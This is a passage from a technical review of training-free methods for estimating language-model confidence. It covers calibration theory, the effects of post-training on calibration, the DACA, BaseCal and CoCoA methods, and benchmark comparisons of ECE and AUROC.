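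Models also change often, and a correction fitted to one version may not suit the next. Ma and colleagues' correction curves did not transfer reliably between models. An agreement score needs no refitting, although its calibration can still differ between versions.

Checking every answer against an outside source takes time and money, and sometimes no source exists. For example, when ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling open conjectures, there was no reference work to consult.

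### Why predicting text rewards calibration

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in a certain kind of context, one token follows 60% of the time and another follows 40% of the time. If the model gives the first token a probability of $q$ and the second $1-q$, its average loss is

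$$\ell(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the model gives probability $q$ to the one that occurs 60% of the time. Its expected log loss is $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.673. At $q = 0.7$ the loss is 0.696, so an overconfident model can reduce its loss by lowering its confidence. For a multiple-choice question, the next token can be the whole answer, which helps explain why Kadavath and colleagues found large pretrained models well calibrated on lettered options.

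The training loss rewards the model for matching its training text, even when that text is false. If most texts repeat a misconception, the model lowers its loss by giving the misconception a high probability.

### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated confidence in a free-text answer, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer should also be calibrated if the model can predict what it will answer before it starts writing.

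Confidence here is an agreement score from 50 samples at temperature 1. A model is semantically calibrated if this score matches how often its most common answer is right.

The argument has three steps:

1. **Miscalibration leaves room to reduce the loss.** Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its most common answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every response that gives this answer by 0.643, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1, lowers its share to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The average loss falls by 0.023, the same saving as in the single-token example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss.
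2. **Pretraining should already have made any improvement that is easy to learn.** This is an assumption, but a fairly weak one, because it does not require the model to be the best possible predictor of text.
3. **The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answer.** The model writes one token at a time, so making one answer less common means changing the probabilities from the first token onwards. That requires an estimate of how likely each possible beginning is to lead to that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, with such estimates available throughout the response, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment. The model has to predict its own answer, but it does not have to know the correct one.

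Only the first step has a complete proof. For the other two, there are proofs of weaker, related claims.

The theory predicts that a base model (one that has not been post-trained) will be calibrated when it answers directly in a word or a sentence. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy. The same goes for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses still uses cross-entropy, so it could preserve calibration.

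The mechanism should also fail when a model reasons step by step. Before working through a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer, so the third step of the argument does not hold.

### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for the mathematics problems, after step-by-step reasoning.

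Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were not better calibrated. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The base version of Mistral-7B and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO.

With step-by-step reasoning, base models became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. This fits the results of Wang, Song and colleagues, whose agreement scores on GSM8K also seemed too low. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

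*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found the opposite error on mathematical reasoning benchmarks, where all of its base models were overconfident, with an ECE above 0.3. This does not refute the theory, which does not cover answers reached through reasoning. But a user cannot assume that a reasoning model's scores will be wrong in a particular direction.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind the theory. They trained small added components to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone, using five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three response styles on GSM8K. The original model was well calibrated where this prediction was accurate. Both prediction and calibration were poor for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences. The test needs no labels, so users could run it on a new task to check whether agreement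 scores may be unreliable.

The experiments are limited evidence for everyday use because every prompt included five worked examples, so a user would need a few answered questions to reproduce the setup. The theory covers only agreement among samples and does not predict whether stated confidence will be calibrated.

### How post-training weakens the signal

Reinforcement learning rewards a different use of probability. Suppose a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40% of the time, and each right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives its first choice with probability $q$, its expected reward is

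$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The reward is highest at $q = 1$, whereas the cross-entropy loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the shift.

Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF and found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of its probabilities. They similarly attribute this to reinforcement learning moving probability towards the preferred answers instead of matching how often each answer occurs. Tan and colleagues also found that post-trained Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Olmo2 models were less well calibrated on TriviaQA than their base models.

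Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU. The table gives ECE over all four answer options for base models and for post-trained models used in the normal chat format.

| Model | Option probabilities: base | Post-trained | P(True): base | Post-trained | Stated percentage: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
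| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

Post-training made all six models more accurate but raised ECE in every case. For option probabilities, average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220. The chat format accounted for only 0.027 of this increase, so most of it came from the training.

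The base models' stated percentages were also badly calibrated, so before post-training, mainly the token probabilities are well calibrated, as the theory would suggest.

Two sets of tests show how calibration changes between stages of post-training. The last stage in both is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right.

| Model and test set | Supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
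|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA (Luo and colleagues) | 0.149 | 0.251 | 0.252 |
| Olmo2-7B on TriviaQA (Tan and colleagues) | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |

DPO worsened ECE in both cases, while RLVR added little to it. However, ECE was already about 0.15 after supervised fine-tuning alone, so training with cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration. The theory assumes that the test questions resemble the training data, but the fine-tuning examples may differ from the test questions.

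*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a larger effect from these later stages. In Mistral and Llama models, DPO and RLVR increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. A model's ECE can stay about the same while its most confident errors become more common.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests why RLVR is unlikely to restore calibration. The researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the starting model and found that it nearly always gave the token stating the final decision a very high probability. Reinforcement learning can only favour responses that the model already produces, so it had no suitably cautious ones to reward. In the same work, supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration but a smaller gain in accuracy.

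Benchmark scoring adds to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

### DACA: matching the base model's confidence

If base models are better calibrated than post-trained ones, their probabilities can stand in for missing labels. Luo and colleagues' Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) uses a base model to choose a temperature for a post-trained model. They designed it mainly for multiple-choice questions.

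The simplest version would give both models the same unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that brings their probabilities closest together. This fails when the models prefer different answers. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives option A a probability of 0.4 while the post-trained model gives it 0.95. Temperature scaling cannot move 0.95 below 0.5, so the closest match is at an infinite temperature, which gives both options a probability of 0.5. The base model's 0.4 is also a poor target, because the post-trained model is usually more accurate and may have corrected the base model's mistake.

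DACA therefore ignores questions on which the models disagree. For the rest, it chooses the temperature $\tau$ that minimises the average of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i(\tau)}$$

where $p_i$ is the base model's probability for option $i$ and $q_i(\tau)$ is the post-trained model's probability after temperature scaling. It fits only one number, $\tau$, for each task.

The table compares DACA's ECE with that of ordinary temperature scaling. GPT-4o's base model is not public, so Luo and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B in its place.

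| Model | Test set | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | 0.212 | 0.070 | – |

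DACA does about as well as temperature scaling with labels. On MMLU, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. Each subject had few labelled questions, which put temperature scaling with labels at a disadvantage. Because the test sets were so small, chance also accounts for part of the remaining error.

The GPT-4o result shows that the base model can come from a different family, but its own calibration matters. Gemma-3-12B had the lowest ECE of the three base models tested, at 0.044, and gave the best result. With Llama-3-8B, whose own ECE was 0.095, GPT-4o's ECE fell only to 0.080.

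For free text, Luo and colleagues applied DACA to P(True). On TruthfulQA, this reduced Qwen2.5-32B's ECE from 0.310 to 0.052.

Luo and colleagues also report that DACA improves selective prediction, because answers above a fixed confidence threshold are more often right after the correction. This result can improve even if the scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since lowering overconfident scores leaves fewer answers above the threshold. A user could get a similar effect by raising the threshold.

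### BaseCal: scoring the answer with the base model

BaseCal works with free text and has two versions. In the first, BaseCal-ReEval, the post-trained model writes the answer and the base model then reads it. The confidence score is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens:

$$c(x, y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This version fits nothing, but it requires running a second model of the same size on every answer.

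The second version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids the extra run. It learns to convert the post-trained model's final-layer activations into those the base model would have produced, then passes the result through the base model's output layer to get token probabilities. Tan and colleagues fit this conversion, a matrix and a set of offsets, on unlabelled questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the conversion has about 17 million fitted parameters, compared with one for DACA. The method still counts as training-free as defined here, though barely, because it leaves the model unchanged and does not learn to predict correctness.

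The table gives ECE averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B. WebQuestions is another set of factual questions, and the last column again uses labels.

| Test set | Own token probabilities | Stated confidence | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.315 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
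| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.336 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.379 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.184 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |

Both versions greatly reduce ECE, but the scores are still badly calibrated on Natural Questions and SQuAD. Labels remain much more useful there.

Part of the improvement may come from the base model's lower scores. The post-trained model generated the answer, so it tends to give those words high probabilities, while the base model might have phrased the answer differently. On TriviaQA, BaseCal-ReEval had an average Brier score of 0.182, almost the same as the 0.183 for temperature scaling with labels. Both methods were fairly well calibrated on this dataset, so the base model's scores probably separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the post-trained model's own.

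The MMLU results are stronger evidence that the base model adds useful information. For Llama-3.1-8B, BaseCal-ReEval and temperature scaling had similar ECE (0.038 and 0.031), but BaseCal-ReEval had a much better Brier score (0.147 versus 0.202).

When Tan and colleagues fitted BaseCal-Proj on one question-answering dataset and tested it on another, average ECE hardly changed. But the method needs the post-trained model's activations and the base model's output layer, so it does not work with closed models.

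### How strictly does "own signals only" hold?

Many of these methods use some outside help. The table lists what they need beyond the model being scored.

| Method | Outside help | What the help does |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | A sentence-similarity model | Compares answers with one another, and with shortened versions of themselves |
| Semantic entropy | An entailment model | Decides which answers mean the same thing |
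| Temperature scaling | Labelled answers | Sets one number that rescales all the scores |
| Fitted confidence phrases | Labelled answers | Sets a probability for each phrase |
| T3 | A list of candidate answers | Determines which answers the model argues for |
| DACA | A base model and unlabelled questions | Sets one temperature |
| BaseCal | The base model, plus unlabelled questions for BaseCal-Proj | Recalculates the probability of the answer's tokens |

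SAR lost most of its lead over semantic entropy when Duan and colleagues had OPT-13B judge the similarity of its own answers without help from a separate model. SAR's AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.733, compared with 0.725 for semantic entropy.

Labels greatly improved the calibration of confidence phrases. When Tian and colleagues replaced the survey values with values fitted to the labels of four fifths of their questions, gpt-3.5-turbo's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.166 to 0.064. The area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage fell slightly, from 0.703 to 0.674, so the labels made the scores better calibrated without improving their ranking.

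None of this help involves looking up the answer. Similarity and entailment models compare the model's outputs. Labels show how often the model was right on other questions. DACA uses the same temperature for every question in a task. T3's list narrows the possible answers but does not identify the correct one.

BaseCal comes closest to an exception, because the base model assesses each answer separately. But the base model is an earlier version of the same model, so it is likely to make many of the same errors. The outside components compare, group or rescale answers but add no new evidence about the question.

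## Which method works best?

No method is best for every model and task. Agreement among samples usually ranked answers best in tests of small models that did not reason at length. Stated confidence did better for reasoning models and in tests of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Averaging the two worked well for reasoning models, but combining signals gave mixed results elsewhere. Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measured the scores.

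### Tests that favour agreement

In the largest comparison, a 2025 honesty study, Ni and colleagues tested three models on about 70,000 questions from ten factual datasets and scored each model's greedy answer. To measure agreement, they compared this answer with 20 samples, either by word overlap or by asking a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, whether each sample meant the same thing.

The table shows AUROC averaged over each of two groups of five datasets. Another method in the study was trained on questions from Group 1, but this does not affect the training-free scores.

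| Score | Qwen2.5-7B: group 1 | Group 2 | Qwen2.5-14B: group 1 | Group 2 | Llama-3-8B: group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence, ten examples in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
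| Agreement by word overlap | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Agreement by meaning | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Agreement by meaning had the best average score on group 1 for all three models, but on group 2 only for Llama. Results also varied widely between datasets. On TriviaQA, agreement by meaning had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.90, while the next best method scored 0.70 to 0.81. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where each question requires several facts, it scored 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-14B, while stated confidence with ten examples scored 0.73 and 0.76.

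Qwen2.5-32B also graded the answers as right or wrong. It could mistake two different answers for the same one both when measuring agreement and when grading, which might make agreement by meaning look better than it is.

The method with the best ranking did not have the best calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B, agreement by meaning had an ECE of 0.16 on group 1 and 0.27 on group 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.20 for word overlap. DACA, which sets a temperature using the base model, had the lowest ECE of the three, at 0.10 and 0.11. Ni and colleagues found that it mostly chose temperatures between 5 and 10, which brought confidence closer to the model's low accuracy on every dataset. But DACA's AUROC was only 0.68 on group 1.

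Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, compared four training-free scores on Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off. They had first trained the model further on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The table averages the results over five mathematics datasets and five factual ones. They used ten samples to measure agreement.

| Score | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Factual: ECE | Factual: AUROC |
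|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Token probabilities | 0.172 | 0.843 | 0.559 | 0.717 |
| P(True) | 0.343 | 0.859 | 0.531 | 0.694 |
| Agreement | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |

Agreement had the best averages on both mathematics and factual questions, and the highest AUROC of the four methods on seven of the ten datasets. But its calibration was worse on factual questions, where accuracy fell from 64% to 31% while mean agreement fell only from 0.74 to 0.63. The mathematics averages are also less certain than they look, because four of the five datasets have only 30 to 45 problems each.

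### When token probabilities rank better

In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on four datasets, mostly with 500 questions each. One dataset, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions. Agreement here means the average similarity among five samples. CoCoA, explained below, combines sequence probability with agreement and uses ten samples.

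| Test set | Stated: ECE | Agreement: ECE | Sequence probability: ECE | CoCoA: ECE | Stated: AUROC | Agreement: AUROC | Sequence probability: AUROC | CoCoA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.183 | – | 0.203 | 0.160 | 0.646 | – | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.309 | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
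| GSM8K | 0.335 | – | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.548 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Sequence probability ranked answers better than agreement on both datasets where Hobelsberger and colleagues report results for both methods. Sequence probability's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.841 in their study, compared with 0.66 to 0.78 in the honesty study. Answer length probably explains much of this difference. In the honesty study, Qwen2.5-7B answered 60% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and sequence probability had an ECE of 0.53. If the probabilities were consistently too low, they averaged about 7%, which suggests that the model often wrote whole sentences instead of just a name.

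One weakness of the comparison is that the methods did not all score the same answers. On TriviaQA, the model was right 50% of the time when it also had to state its confidence and 61% of the time in the tests of sequence probability.

Second, Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled sequence probability and CoCoA to run from 0 to 1 within each test set. The least uncertain answer got a confidence of 1, and the most uncertain 2% or so got 0. An answer's confidence therefore depended on the other questions in the test, so the ECE figures do not show how well calibrated these scores would be for a single new question.

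### Tests that favour stated confidence

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reached the opposite conclusion about agreement. It tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions, one of which was later excluded because its reference answer was disputed. Each model answered with a stated confidence, then rated that answer in a second call and answered the question three more times. The second-call rating, P(True), is a number the model wrote, not a token probability.

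| Score | DeepSeek Flash: ECE | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| P(True), stated | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.032 | 0.973 | 0.075 | 0.926 |

These results are based on very few mistakes, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Claude. AUROC averages over the wrong answers, so each of DeepSeek's mistakes counts for a ninth of the total. If one mistake moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC would fall by 0.11. Fewer than two such moves would equal the 0.19 gap in AUROC between stated confidence and agreement.

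Using only three samples also put agreement at a disadvantage. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers matched all three samples, so no right answer could score higher than them. This alone limited AUROC to (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.778, and the measured value was 0.765. More samples might have separated some of these answers from the right ones. In the honesty study, increasing the samples from two to twenty raised the AUROC of agreement by meaning from 0.680 to 0.736 for Qwen2.5-7B on group 1. Stated confidence with ten examples scored 0.689, which was better than agreement with two samples but worse than agreement with twenty.

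Grading errors also affected the results. The automatic grader marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong, but a manual check found that four of them were right. Marking a correct, high-confidence answer wrong makes the model look overconfident. The researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so some answers marked right may be wrong.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* provides stronger evidence for stated confidence, covering thousands of questions. With eight samples for each method, averaged stated confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement on 13 of 17 tasks. The exceptions were law, physics, engineering and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On law, agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence 0.594.

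The advantage of stated confidence was much smaller than on the 100 TriviaQA questions. Averaged over subject groups, it was 0.03 to 0.09 with two samples and 0.01 to 0.03 with eight. Stated confidence therefore seems to rank answers better in these reasoning models, but a gap of 0.19 is not typical.

Long reasoning may be part of the explanation. With gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, agreement was much weaker after long reasoning than after short answers that used the same total number of tokens, while stated confidence remained strong. A single long chain may already compare several possible answers, so further samples could add less information.

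### The same answer with a different score

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so the same answer can get different scores. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this affects comparisons between these scores and the confidence a model states. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question-answering datasets.

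Each model first gave a short answer and a confidence in one response. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed. They then placed different text before the answer and recomputed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | Token score: AUROC | Stated confidence: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
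| The question with an instruction to give only a short answer | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| The original prompt, which also asks for a confidence | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

The token score ranks answers better than stated confidence with the original prompt, but worse when only the question precedes the answer. The prompt's instruction to answer briefly makes the most difference. Without it, a model asked for the capital of Australia might begin with "The capital of Australia is", so "Canberra" gets a low probability as the first word even if the model would almost always name that city.

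Changing the prompt altered the calibration gap between the token score and stated confidence by about as much as the gap itself. With the question alone, the ECE of the two scores differed by 0.304 on average, and switching to the original prompt changed this gap by an average of 0.287. Whether the change favoured the token score or stated confidence depended on accuracy. The original prompt made the token score overconfident in all 20 combinations, but still improved its ECE in eight of the ten where accuracy was above 50%. It improved it in none where accuracy was below 50%. In eight of the 20 combinations, switching prompts changed which score was better calibrated, by more than chance would explain.

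Kim and Kang's ECE gap also depended on how they scored answers. Requiring an exact text match changed the gap by 0.181 when the prompt contained only the question, but by just 0.005 with the original prompt. Computing ECE in different ways changed the gap by 0.027 or less.

Stated confidence also depends on wording. When Kim and Kang asked models to rate a correct TriviaQA answer, the models gave the dataset's standard form 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. In the tests of DeepSeek and Claude, switching to an equivalent prompt changed confidence in the same answer by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and moved the confidence of 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

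These findings help explain why studies disagree about stated confidence and token probabilities. Kim and Kang did not test agreement, so the conflict over agreement must come from other differences, such as the models and the number of samples. They recommend that anyone using token probabilities to decide whether to show an answer read those probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer. A threshold chosen under one prompt may not work under another.

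### CoCoA

CoCoA is the alternative to SAR that Vashurin and colleagues proposed. For an answer $y$ and samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$, it multiplies the answer's uncertainty by its average difference from the samples:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y) = u(y) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - g(y, y^{(i)})\bigr)$$

Here $u(y)$ is an uncertainty score computed from token probabilities, such as the negative log probability of the sequence. As in SAR, $g$ measures how similar two texts are, and lower scores mean higher confidence.

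Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital four times, with "Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra" once and "Sydney" once. The software could show either city:

- If it shows "Canberra", with a probability of 0.5, then $u$ is 0.69. With similarities of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.1 to the samples, the average difference is 0.25 and CoCoA is 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.17.
- If it shows "Sydney", with a probability of 0.3, then $u$ is 1.20. With similarities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the average difference is 0.675 and CoCoA is 0.81.

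SAR and semantic entropy would give both answers the same score.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The table shows their prediction rejection ratios for greedy answers, averaged over the three models; higher is better. "Agreement" is the average similarity among all the samples, and CoCoA uses sequence probability for $u$.

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
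|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Agreement | 0.437 | 0.320 | 0.140 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
| SAR | 0.452 | 0.449 | 0.105 |
| CoCoA | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |

CoCoA improved on sequence probability for every model and task in these tests with greedy decoding. When the answer was the most probable of several samples, perplexity was a better base score than sequence probability, and combining it with agreement helped in eight of nine cases. Multiplying the two signals worked better than adding them.

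Because CoCoA multiplies two uncertainties, a low value for either one can make an answer look certain. If every sample matches the answer exactly, CoCoA is zero however low the answer's probability. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest the more cautious rule of taking the larger of the two uncertainties, so that either one can flag an answer, but they did not test it.

Their own results for CoCoA were mixed. It had the lowest ECE on SQuAD and GSM8K, but agreement was better calibrated on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, CoCoA's AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.838 for sequence probability alone, perhaps partly because the similarity model is weak with numbers. In selective prediction on TriviaQA, keeping only answers with a rescaled CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy from 61% to 87% and retained 53% of the answers.

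### Does combining other signals help?

The best evidence for combining signals comes from reasoning models. In the study of 17 tasks, the simple average of stated confidence and agreement with eight samples had a higher AUROC than either score alone on every task. Even on law, where one signal was weak, its AUROC was 0.681, compared with 0.668 for agreement alone.

The same average did not reliably help DeepSeek Flash or Claude Sonnet 5. It raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 and lowered Claude's from 0.937 to 0.926. The models made so few mistakes that both changes could be chance. Stated confidence was much better than agreement in this test, so giving them equal weight could easily make the result worse.

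Ding tried a different combination on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, ranking the answers by agreement, stated confidence and P(True) and averaging the three ranks. The average rank had a correlation of 0.30 with correctness, no better than the 0.31 for agreement alone. ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.13, but this may have little to do with the signals. Ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, which is close to GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy of 51% to 58% on GPQA in Ding's main tests. On a test with 90% accuracy, the same method would make confidence far too low.

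### What each method needs

Many methods take more computing time mainly because they generate extra samples. In Ni and colleagues' 2026 tests, generating one answer to a mathematics problem took 0.37 seconds on average, while sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement took 3.2 seconds.

The call counts in the table include the call that writes the answer and assume typical sample counts from the experiments. $N$ is the number of answer options. A score marked "yes" is meant to be read as the probability that the answer is right, but it may be badly calibrated.

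| Method | Access and outside help | Model calls per question | Probability of being right? | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | 1 | No, only of the exact wording | Ranking answers on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 2 | Yes | Ranking answers to AMC 2024 mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B |
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | Yes | Calibration on TriviaQA with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 |
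| Agreement | Text; often a second model to match free-text answers | 10–20 | Yes | Mathematics with Qwen3-8B; TriviaQA in the honesty study |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities; an entailment model | About 10 | No | Ranking outputs of 86 to 210 characters |
| SAR | Token probabilities; a similarity model | 6–11 | No | Ranking outputs of more than 210 characters |
| T3 | Text; a list of options | $N + 3$ | Yes | Classification and multiple choice with GPT-3.5 |
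| DINCO | Token probabilities or text; an entailment model | Compute of about 13 samples | Yes | Calibration on SimpleQA with GPT-4.1 |
| CaliDist | Token probabilities or text; 200 labelled questions | $N$ | Yes | CommonsenseQA with Qwen3-8B |
| BASC | Token probabilities; about 800 responses in advance | 1 | Yes | Calibration of small reasoning models |
| DACA | Token probabilities; a base model; unlabelled questions | 1 | Yes | Calibration on multiple-choice medical questions |
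| BaseCal-ReEval | A base model's token probabilities | 1, plus one run of the base model | Yes | Calibration on MMLU and TriviaQA |
| CoCoA | Token probabilities; a similarity model | About 11 | No | Ranking translations and summaries |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | Text | 2–8 | Yes | Ranking answers from reasoning models |

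## Which errors do a model's own signals miss?

A model's own signals miss errors that the model makes consistently. If it has learned something false, it gives the false answer a high probability and repeats it in every sample, and its stated confidence is high. The signals also make correct answers look unreliable when a question has several right answers, because the samples differ. A second model, retrieved documents and labelled answers can each catch some of the repeated errors, but they take extra work and introduce new errors, and different models often make the same mistakes.

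### Ten samples, one wrong answer

Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney", a single token, with a probability of 0.97, so ten samples will all be "Sydney" about 74% of the time. Suppose that happens, and the model also states 95% confidence and gives Sydney a P(True) of 0.95. When asked about the alternatives separately, it gives Canberra 0.20 and Melbourne 0.10. In T3's second step, it gives Sydney 0.85 with the arguments in one order and 0.75 in the other.

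| Method | Calculation | Score for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | One token | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.95 |
| P(True) | – | 0.95 |
| Agreement | 10 / 10 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | −log 0.97 | 0.03 |
| SAR | −log(0.97 + 1,000 × 9 × 0.97) | −9.07 |
| CoCoA | 0.03 × 0 | 0 |
| Temperature scaling, $T$ = 2.5 | Applied to 0.97 | 0.80 |
| DINCO | Average of 0.95 / 1.25 and 1 | 0.88 |
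| T3 | Average of 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy, SAR and CoCoA are all at or near their minimum, which indicates high confidence. More samples would not help, because they reduce only estimation error, and nearly all of the error here is model error. DACA could only rescale the score, and BaseCal relies on a base model that probably learned the same mistake.

T3 and DINCO give somewhat lower scores because they make the model consider Canberra. How much this helps depends on what else the model has learned. If it can write that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, the argument for Canberra might be stronger than the argument for its original answer. If it has learned nothing that supports Canberra, the argument will be weak and the score will stay high.

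### Self-consistent errors

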